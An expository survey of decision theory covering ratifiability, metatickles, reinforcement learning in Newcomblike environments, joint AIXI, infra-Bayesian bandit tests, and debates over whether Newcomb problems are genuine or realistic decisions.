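Jeffrey, who later rejected Newcomb problems altogether, at first tried to bring his evidential theory into line with causal judgments about them. His maxim, as Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, states it, is to make decisions that one can ratify once one has made them. Jeffrey defined this only informally. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise version. Let

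U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(B and K)

be the value of doing B according to the credences the agent would have on learning that she does A, where the states K are outside her influence. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

The definition of ratifiability separates deciding on an act from performing it. An agent who has decided on A asks whether she would now rather do B. If she has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem, she is 99% confident that the opaque box is full, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. If she has decided to take both, she is 99% confident that the opaque box is empty, so taking one is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, because taking both is worth $1,000 more whichever act she has decided on.

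Neither Savage's framework nor Jeffrey's can express this definition on its own. Savage's has no probabilities for states given acts. Jeffrey's has them, but its algebra doesn't mark which propositions the act can't influence, so the modeller must identify those by making causal judgments. Skyrms points out that once the modeller has done so, maximising expected utility over the states is a simpler way to find the causal answer. He therefore thinks the concept is mainly valuable for what it reveals about deliberation and about equilibrium in games.

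In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. If the man decides on Aleppo, going there is worth 0.1 and staying in Damascus is worth 9.9, and these values are reversed if he decides to stay. Other problems have more than one ratifiable act. Skyrms describes a nice demon who never errs and rewards the agent for doing what the demon predicted, with a payoff of 1 for going left and 2 for going right. Both acts are ratifiable. If the agent starts out 90% confident that she will go left, CDT assigns going left an expected value of 0.9 and going right 0.2, so it recommends going left, which has the smaller payoff.

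Skyrms uses the same case to show that deliberation can't always bring EDT and CDT into agreement. Because the demon never errs, the evidential values of left and right stay at 1 and 2 until the agent decides. If she settles on left, the causal values approach 1 and 0. The proof assumes that her credences in the states given each act change continuously, and that nobody could exploit her changes of mind with bets she is certain to lose.

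Ratifiability also limits what an agent can know about herself. Skyrms proves that if she knows that she will maximise causal expected utility, and knows how she would break any tie, she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, she is sure from the start that she will take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, nobody could have this knowledge, because there is no ratifiable act to be certain of. (The proof allows credences in one's own acts, which Spohn rejects.)

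When no act is ratifiable, Skyrms suggests that the agent may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected utility. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, also holds that an unratifiable act can be the rational choice in a version of Death in Damascus. In the original story, Skyrms's suggestion makes the man's choice depend a lot on chance, since his current expected utilities depend on how far he has got in his deliberation.

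### Tossing a coin

A mixed act, which leaves the choice to a chance device, sometimes restores a ratifiable option. If the man tosses a fair coin that Death can't foresee, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Each city is then worth 5, so the man has no reason to go against the toss.

This solution changes the problem by adding an option that the story may not allow. Skyrms notes that randomising might carry a penalty, or that the predictor might foresee the result of the toss. Schwarz makes a similar point about an agent who remains undecided. Being undecided protects her much less if Death can foresee how her indecision will resolve.

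Joyce shows that mixing can fail even when it carries no penalty and is unpredictable. Suppose the agent in Murder Lesion decides to shoot if a fair coin lands heads. If this decision gives her no evidence about the lesion, her credence that she has it stays at 0.3. Shooting is still worth 4 and refraining 0, so the coin toss is worth 2 and she would rather shoot outright. The coin helps in Damascus because Death responds to the man's plan, whereas the lesion doesn't respond to anything she decides.

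### Metatickles

Jeffrey and Ellery Eells hoped that deliberation itself would make EDT agree with CDT. Eells extended the tickle defence to agents who notice no particular urge to act. A rational agent can at least know her own beliefs and desires, and Eells called a proposition T that describes them a metatickle. If whatever the predictor detected influences her act only through these beliefs and desires, then

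P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

for every state S and act A. Once she knows T, her act is no longer evidence about the opaque box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

It is less clear how the agent gets to that point. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes an earlier model by Skyrms in which the agent gradually becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act has the higher evidential value. Let d be her credence in a full box given one-boxing minus her credence in a full box given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher value if 1,000,000d exceeds 1,000, which means d is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that d shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent with a large d therefore moves towards one-boxing until d falls to 0.001, where the two acts have equal evidential value. She stops there, nearly sure she will take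 one box. CDT forbids one-boxing, so the theories still disagree.

Huttegger questions why the agent should stop examining herself just because two acts look equally good. In his model, d keeps shrinking no matter how confident she is that she will choose either act. Once d falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher value, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

Khan shows that this repair doesn't carry over to Death in Damascus. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and the journey subtracts 1, and let x and y be the man's credences that Death is in Aleppo, given that he stays in Damascus and given that he flees to Aleppo. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing 9 − 10y, so staying is better if x + y exceeds 0.9. Deliberation brings x and y together, but if they move equally far, their sum doesn't change. If he starts with x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, the sum is 1 and he becomes certain that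 he will stay. If the sum starts below 0.9, he becomes certain that he will flee. A causal deliberator ends up indifferent. An evidential deliberator would do the same only if his credences changed at exactly the right relative speeds, which Khan considers contrived. Newcomb's problem is easier because the comparison there depends on the difference between two credences, and deliberation removes that difference.

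The defence has limits even in Newcomb's problem. Lewis objected that it covers only agents who know their own minds, while decision theory should also advise people who don't. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, but he accepts that the reconciliation can fail if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she makes decisions. Such an agent thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel also objected that even where EDT gives the right recommendation, it doesn't do so for the right reasons.

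### Learning from rewards

So far the agent has known the problem and only had to think it through. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without a description of the problem and learns from the rewards its acts bring. The standard theory models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and act. They don't depend on the agent's policy, which here means the probabilities with which it chooses its acts.

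Under this assumption, an act's average reward is the same whether the agent performs it every day or once a year, so the agent can try each act, record the rewards and favour the act with the highest average. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* says the assumption makes many proofs of successful learning possible.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives an example in which a randomised trial fails. Suppose a self-driving car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving may well do better in the trial. But if the makers then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn to cut in front of them, and the trial's results will no longer hold.

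Bell and colleagues therefore let rewards and transitions depend on the policy as well as on the act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

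so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But whatever p is, the agent's records show that taking both boxes earns 5 more. It takes both more and more often, p falls to zero, and it ends up earning 5.

Their main theorem explains this result. It covers value-based agents, which estimate the value of each act in each state and favour the acts with the highest estimates. If such an agent's policy settles and it has explored enough, its estimates approach the rewards that the acts bring under that policy. If it were still regularly performing an act that was worse than another, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the policy would change again. So the agent can settle only on a policy whose acts are all best, given that it follows that policy. This is ratifiability, with the policy as the decision and each choice as the act.

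The theorem requires the agent to have accurate estimates and, in the long run, to almost always choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that three common learning rules produce accurate estimates if the agent tries every act infinitely often and the rewards vary continuously with the policy. An agent that stops exploring could settle on one-boxing, because it might never find out that taking both boxes pays more.

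The result also depends on how one formalises the predictor. Bell and colleagues' predictor detects the probabilities in the agent's policy but can't foresee which act the agent will draw from it. In most versions of the story, the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy. Formalised that way, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which one-boxing earns more on average if the predictor is accurate enough, so the agent would learn to take one box.

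### When learning never settles

Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. The agent may still be unable to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best.

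A common kind of learner, epsilon-greedy, nearly always performs the act with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries another. It never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't converge. If it mostly goes to Aleppo, Death is mostly there too, and the estimate for Aleppo falls until it is below the estimate for Damascus. The agent then switches, and the same thing happens in Damascus.

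A softmax learner mixes more smoothly, giving every act some probability and higher probabilities to acts with higher estimated values. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, the expected value of going to Damascus is 10p and that of going to Aleppo is 10 − 5p, so the only ratifiable policy has p = 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if it came to favour the act with the higher estimate slowly enough.

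An agent that uses softmax can also fail to settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them equally, but near that policy each round of learning tends to push the agent away from it. They prove that the agent almost surely never settles. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

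An agent that does converge may still choose badly. Suppose it plays a game with an opponent who uses the same policy, and each receives 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. An agent that has settled on *b* receives half of what it could, and finds no reason in its records to change.

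These failures all arise because the agent adjusts a policy but records the values of single acts. Bell and colleagues note that an agent that learned the values of whole policies would in principle avoid these failures, though it isn't clear how practical this would be.

### Universal agents that predict their own acts

AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. It treats its acts as inputs from outside the world, much as a person playing a video game presses buttons without being part of the game. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way to put the agent inside the world. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single universal predictor for the whole history, including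 the agent's own acts. An act can then be evidence about which process generates the history, so the agent reasons somewhat like the action-evidential agent of Everitt, Leike and Hutter.

Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem about universal prediction to show that the predictor can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the act before it. For some infinite sequences of acts, the probability it gives to the next percept matching does not converge to 1, even though every previous percept has matched. The probability it gives to the whole series of matching percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor always keeps that probability above some fixed positive value, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

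The universal predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the processes it considers stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever the acts are. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

In the negative result, an adversary may choose the acts. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because they can't assume that the agent predicts itself well, since AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any process among its hypotheses. But joint AIXI might never choose one of the troublesome sequences of acts, and they leave open whether it would behave well in practice. Another approach uses reflective oracles to enlarge the set of hypotheses so that it includes the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, although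 it still assumes unlimited computing power.

### Planning for the worst case

If none of an agent's hypotheses describes the true environment, the agent may become confident in a false one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a pseudonymous co-author introduced in 2020, is meant for such agents. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the members. The agent evaluates each policy by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

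When the agent makes an observation, it still counts the payoffs from cases it has ruled out. Suppose a policy earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads, and the coin lands tails. The agent keeps 0.5 × 10 = 5 as a constant in the policy's value and weights what happens after tails by 0.5. It then rescales the result. Keeping the constant makes later evaluations agree with the original plan, as in updateless choice.

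*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests a simple version of such an agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives random rewards. When its set contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems, as it should.

In a second test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the possible probabilities. A uniform prior would also have favoured the second arm, as the paper acknowledges, so the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage here only over Bayesian agents whose priors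 favour the first.

The most informative test involved a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two possibilities. All the agents had the same prior about which arm was which. "Greedy" agents always chose the act that looked best, and those using Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis at random from their credences and acted as if it were true. Regret is how far an agent's expected reward fell below that of the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

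| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
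| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull then adds an average of 9.6 to the regret, so in the risky worlds the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled it 99 times out of 100.

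The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong, no better than a greedy one whose prior was right, and far worse when the world was probably safe. Whether its worst-case rule is worth using despite that loss depends on how likely the prior is to be badly wrong. Anyone who could estimate that likelihood could also include it in a prior, so the case for the rule is strongest when no estimate is available.

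The same paper reports that its agent also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, where Bell and colleagues' learners can fail. In Newcomb's problem, the agent succeeded by comparing whole policies and accounting for how the predictor would respond to each. The worst-case rule played no part in that success, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and so had only one hypothesis. The current version handles only problems with a single state and a few hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

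## Why authors leave problems out

Most decision theorists, like the designers of the infra-Bayesian agent, state some limit to their methods. Lewis declined to advise agents who think they have foreknowledge of chance events, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that somebody has to supply FDT's logical arrows. A stated limit may simply narrow what the author claims for the theory. It may also protect the theory from a counterexample, if the author dismisses the case but still recommends the theory as widely as before. One test is whether the author's reason for excluding a case would also exclude cases in which the theory gives a welcome answer.

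### Small worlds

Savage restricted his theory to what he called small worlds, an idea he explained by contrasting two proverbs. The economist Ken Binmore writes in *Making decisions in large worlds* that a world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you can't cross before you come to them. Savage called it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. The first half of his book develops expected utility theory for small worlds. The second half tries different ideas for large ones, and Binmore reports that the few people who know of it usually call it a failure.

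On Binmore's reading, an agent who looks before she leaps not only lists states but also imagines every course her evidence might take and asks what she would believe at the end of each. If no single set of initial credences would produce all her answers by conditioning, she revises the answers until one would. Conditioning then requires no new judgement, because she has already thought about everything she might learn. If she could learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, she would have 1,024 complete sets of answers to think through, and with thirty questions she would have over a billion. If events take a course she never examined, she may reasonably think again instead of conditioning.

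Savage had no rule for recognising a small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. The person using the theory therefore has to decide, and she may not know what she has overlooked. She could treat whether she has looked far enough as a further decision problem, but its states would have to include possibilities she hasn't thought of.

Savage's restriction to small worlds excludes many cases that pose no special difficulty for his theory. He thought people couldn't plan a picnic or play chess by working out every possibility in advance. The restriction doesn't exclude Newcomb's problem, which needs only two states and two acts, and to which his framework gives opposite answers depending on the choice of states. It therefore narrows his claim without protecting it from difficult cases. It would protect the claim if people called a world large only after the theory had given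 bad advice.

### Is Newcomb's problem a decision?

Jeffrey's way of valuing acts favours one-boxing in Newcomb problems, and he came to regard this as a difficulty. For a time he accepted that these were decision problems and that two-boxing was the solution. In the chapter *Decision*, he argues instead that they are "ill posed as decision problems".

Jeffrey's argument starts from what happens to an agent's credences while she deliberates. As the student makes up her mind, her credence that she will study rises or falls, but her credence in passing stays at 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Jeffrey calls this constancy rigidity. He thinks it is how an agent shows that she regards the act as promoting the outcome.

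In Newcomb's problem, the acts are supposed to be good evidence about the box, and the contents of the box good evidence about the acts. Let A be taking both boxes and B the box being empty. Then

P(A)/P(not A) = [P(A | B) · P(B | not A)] / [(1 − P(A | B)) · P(B | A)].

If P(A | B) and P(B | A) are both 0.99 and P(B | not A) is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1, so the agent must be exactly undecided between the two acts. She can't become more inclined towards either one without giving up one of the probabilities in the story.

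This is a fair complaint about the version by Everitt and colleagues, which specifies the probability of each act given the contents of the box, together with an even prior. Most authors specify only the predictor's accuracy given each act. An agent can keep both accuracies at 0.99 while she grows more confident of two-boxing, as long as P(A | B) also rises. When P(A) reaches 0.9, P(A | B) is about 0.999.

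More fundamentally, Jeffrey argues that rigidity holds for the wrong propositions. He illustrates this with the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose a smoker has credence 0.3 that she carries the bad variant. Carriers continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For non-carriers, the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. Her credence in cancer is then 0.093 given that she continues and 0.025 given that she quits. Jeffrey's results are consistent with utilities of 100 for smoking without cancer, 95 for quitting without cancer, 1 for smoking with cancer and 0 for quitting with cancer.

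| | Continue | Quit | Advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure which variant she has | 90.8 | 92.6 | −1.8 |
| Sure she has the bad variant | 80.2 | 76 | 4.2 |
| Sure she has the good variant | 99.01 | 94.05 | 4.96 |

The probabilities given the gene stay constant, but those given the act do not. If she became sure of her gene, her credence that she would continue smoking would settle at 0.9 or 0.5 rather than near 0 or 1. Jeffrey concludes that she is not so much deciding whether to continue as finding out what her genes have determined. She should prefer to continue, but continuing and quitting aren't options for her.

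For Newcomb's problem itself, he imagines that the choice and the prediction are independent draws from an urn containing an unknown proportion of tickets marked "1" and "2". Suppose the agent views the urn as she would after seeing *t* tickets, all marked "2". Her credence that the opaque box is empty is then 1/(t + 3) higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing. This difference is 1/3 when t is 0 and falls to 0.001 when t is 997, after which two-boxing has the higher evidential value. By then she is 99.9% sure that she will take both boxes.

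Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that Jeffrey underestimates what deliberation tells an agent about her own acts. Her beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her act, so by deciding she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. A smoker who resolves to quit can become confident that she will, even if she believes that 90% of people with her gene keep smoking. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to EDT.

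The reply is more convincing for boxes than for cigarettes. Jeffrey points out that people who have repeatedly "quit" know how little a resolution can reveal, but he concedes that anyone can surely take one box or two, and someone standing in front of the boxes still needs advice, whatever we call her situation.

Jeffrey's exclusion protects EDT. He writes that once Newcomb problems are excluded, the evidential value of an act is an adequate guide to choice. But his reason for excluding them also applies where EDT needs no protection. If petting the kitten were worth 7 instead of 1, petting would have an evidential value of −1 and refraining −2, so EDT and CDT would both recommend petting. Infection would still influence both the act and the illness, so by Jeffrey's criterion the agent would still have nothing to decide. His criterion is therefore not just a way to protect EDT, but it implausibly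 implies that many ordinary choices aren't decisions.

### What "accurate" means

Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that Newcomb's problem has no determinate answer because calling a predictor "accurate" may mean only that he is usually right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people take both boxes. A predictor who always predicts two-boxing is right 90% of the time, yet all 100 one-boxers find an empty box. Taking one box is then worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000, so even EDT recommends taking both. Robert Stalnaker recalls that when he first heard of the problem, he thought a predictor could succeed in this way.

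Neal answers that the problem should require the predictor to be accurate given each act, which measures its skill regardless of how many people choose each option. The lazy predictor has an accuracy of 1 for two-boxers and 0 for one-boxers. The average is 0.5, just below Lewis's threshold of 0.5005. With an accuracy of 0.9 for both groups, EDT and CDT disagree again. Levi's argument therefore shows that some versions of the problem are incomplete, but not that the problem has no answer.

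Even accuracy given each act isn't enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing if the agent knows something that most people don't. Suppose half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can always tell the two groups apart. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a participant who knows that she chose the probability of 0.8 can infer that her box is full, whichever way her random choice turns out. Under EDT, she should then take both boxes.

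### Could the problem ever arise?

Several philosophers set Newcomb's problem aside as something nobody will ever face. J. L. Mackie held that no conceivable situation fits everything the story naturally suggests. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls the problem a science-fictional situation that no real person has faced or will face. José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who disagrees to describe a complete case and explain how a rational agent could come to have the required conditional probabilities.

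Bermúdez denies that Newcomb problems ever arise, but whether he is right can depend on how they are defined. As Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Bermúdez counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. A voter may take her own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people are voting too. A Calvinist may take resisting temptation as a sign that God has already chosen him for heaven. Bermúdez accepts that people face these choices but denies that they are Newcomb problems, because a realistic agent can first gather the available evidence about the hidden fact, and she then learns nothing more from her act. Other contributors define the problem differently. Huw Price and Yang Liu apply the name to a case in which they think the choice should count as causing the prediction, while Joyce's definition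 excludes any such influence.

Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge with a case that requires no future technology and meets thirteen conditions. The participants are human beings who care only about the money and play once. Some take one box, some take both, and some think carefully. The predictor is part of the physical world, examines each participant and fills the boxes before she has ample time to think. The two most important conditions are that the predictor has the same accuracy R for one-boxers and two-boxers, and that nothing a participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her credence of R that the prediction is correct given her act.

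The predictor sorts people into categories, perhaps by birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To learn how each category chooses, it deceives a sample of people into thinking they face a real predictor of some stated accuracy, and records their choices. If the data don't support that accuracy, it repeats the procedure with a new sample and a lower figure until the stated accuracy is correct.

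In Neal's simplest example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% would take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% would. A predictor that guesses the majority choice in each category is right for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To equalise these figures, the predictor also predicts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger category, which makes it right for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. With that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both, while CDT still recommends taking both.

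An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) suggests that such accuracy is attainable. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers to prisoner's dilemmas, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, but a simple rule applied to the answers afterwards would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate how well the rule would do with new people, since Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same answers. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

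### What the participant may know

The condition on a participant's knowledge is harder to meet. If she knows that she belongs to the smaller category, and that the predictor always predicts one-boxing for its members, she knows that her box is full. If she doesn't know her category, because it depends on something like a gene variant, her credence that the prediction is correct is exactly R, whichever act she supposes she will choose.

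Neal also considers participants who know their category but not how its members tend to choose. With R at 0.7, two equally large categories and no reason to expect them to differ, the credence stays at 0.7. If one category contains 80% of people, the credence becomes about 0.72 for those in the larger category and 0.63 for those in the smaller one. Private information can lower it further, as in one example where a participant who knows she has a trait shared by only 20% of people has a credence of 0.56.

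EDT and CDT can conflict even when this condition fails badly. In Neal's most extreme example, a participant has a credence of 0.769 in a correct prediction if she takes one box but only 0.287 if she takes both. The average, 0.528, is still above Lewis's threshold, so under EDT she should take one box.

Bermúdez could still object that the participant will notice which choice she is inclined to make. Neal's calculations treat private information as membership in further groups whose choices the participant can't predict. But she knows that most people with a strong inclination to take both boxes go on to do so, so she might learn from that inclination most of what she would learn from her act. Neal regards private knowledge as the greatest threat to his construction and says that only experience could show whether the construction succeeds. He has at least shown that the problem requires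 no supernatural predictor, which answers Mackie's objection better than Bermúdez's.

### Why the same theory takes two boxes and then one

Neal thinks a rational person takes both boxes when the predictor uses categories. To support this, he describes an impersonal version in which everyone receives the same prediction. Participants learn that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box. The predictor fills every opaque box in the first case and none in the second. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely and that she is typical should be 80% confident that her opaque box is full if she takes only that box. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But in either case, the people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than the people who take one.

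An evidential theorist can reply by comparing many populations. If each case is equally common, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. A causal theorist will answer that people don't choose which population they belong to. The example makes it easier to see how the correlation could arise, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

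Neal also defends a smoking lesion that works by changing people's decision theories. Ahmed had called this absurd, arguing that the lesion would have to make people smoke even if they had never heard of the correlation. Neal replies that everyone might know about the correlation and want to smoke, and differ only in how they decide. Ellery Eells had objected that rational people all decide the same way, but decades of argument about Newcomb's problem suggest that careful people don't.

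Neal reaches the opposite verdict on a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require simulating a participant's thoughts in detail, because her choice might depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulated participant would then be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated. A participant should therefore give equal credence to being the real person and being the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. The expected gain under CDT is

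0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500,

so CDT recommends one box.

This calculation assumes that the simulated participant cares about what the real one receives. If she cared only about her own experiences, the choice would matter to her only if she were real, and CDT would again take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can't tell which of the two she is. So his claim that CDT gives the right answer in every version depends on functionalism, on this concern for the real participant, and on the assumption that only simulation can reach high accuracy.

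Computer programs are easier to predict than people. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that Newcomb's problem is easy to set up for an agent whose code can be copied. Neal agrees that a copy in the same artificial surroundings would allow perfect prediction, but treats this as a different problem from the one about human choice. A theory of how programs should choose therefore cannot set Newcomb's problem aside for the reason Mackie and Ahmed give.

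### Newcomb insurance

Neal does think one variant has no ordinary realisation. In Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the participant must make one of the two bets from Spencer's example: "right", which wins $25 or loses $75, or "wrong", which wins $75 or loses $25.

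| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, both EDT and CDT recommend betting "right" once the participant has chosen her boxes. But for each plan that ends with this bet, there is a plan ending with "wrong" that pays $50 more, whatever the prediction was. Ahmed uses the case against causal theorists who tell one-boxers they could have done better, since followers of CDT could have done better here.

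Neal asks how a causal theorist would choose among whole plans. Let p be her credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Taking one box and betting "wrong" is worth $75, and taking both and betting "wrong" is worth 200p − 25 dollars. The two are equal when p is 0.5. As she leans towards taking both boxes, p falls and taking one looks better. As she leans towards taking one, p rises and taking both looks better. Neal imagines her switching back and forth until a hidden timer runs out. Her final choice depends on passing distractions, so nobody who knows only her category can foresee it.

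An unpredictable choice is incompatible with the accuracy that the story requires. If q is the probability that she ends up with one box, and her choice is independent of the prediction, the prediction is correct with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any q, well below the required 0.75. Only a detailed simulation could predict her, and Neal calculates that in that case CDT, like EDT, recommends taking one box and betting "right".

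The argument covers only participants who choose among whole plans or ignore how they will later bet. Ahmed's main target was a participant who works backwards from the later bet. She knows that she will bet "right", so she compares getting either $125 or −$75 from one box with getting a certain $25 from both. If she starts out thinking that the predictor more likely predicted one-boxing, she takes one box and grows more confident of that choice. Otherwise she takes both. Neal acknowledges that this looks stable, though he doubts that a reflective person would let a first impression decide her choice. A predictor might still foresee such a person's choice from her category.

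Neal rejects "it could never happen" as a way of protecting EDT from Newcomb's problem, but uses a similar reason to protect CDT from Newcomb insurance, though he derives the impossibility from the set-up instead of assuming it. He wonders whether the argument extends to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, who offers two boxes at $1 each. That seems doubtful, because if she puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, she profits even when she predicts correctly only 55% of the time. A slight regularity in how undecided buyers choose might be enough for that accuracy.

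### Problems that treat every agent alike

Causal theorists sometimes say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010), whose own theory is a forerunner of FDT and takes one box, compares this complaint to one about a being who pays people to believe that the sky is green. He answers it by limiting his claim to decision-determined problems, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent decides or would decide, not on how she decides. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor pays anyone who takes one box, whatever her reasons. The class excludes problems in which a being pays only those who choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first, or pays people for following CDT.

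The restriction makes the claim more precise, but it is hard to apply consistently. Against the predictor that uses categories, a one-boxer in the larger category finds the million 13.9% of the time and a one-boxer in the smaller category always finds it, so the same decision is worth $139,000 on average to the first and $1,000,000 to the second. Read strictly, the restriction excludes the most realistic version of Newcomb's problem.

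A looser reading could let the payoff depend on traits that the agent doesn't control. Yudkowsky seems to need this for one of his examples, in which a gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. His theory recommends chewing, and he counts this as a success, although the risk depends on the gene as well as the decision. But if the payoff can depend on a gene, it can also depend on a category that correlates with one-boxing. FDT then faces the difficulty that MacAskill raised about a predictor who relies on nationality. Neal adds that to take one box, FDT would have to suppose that a different decision now would go with different choices by past participants.

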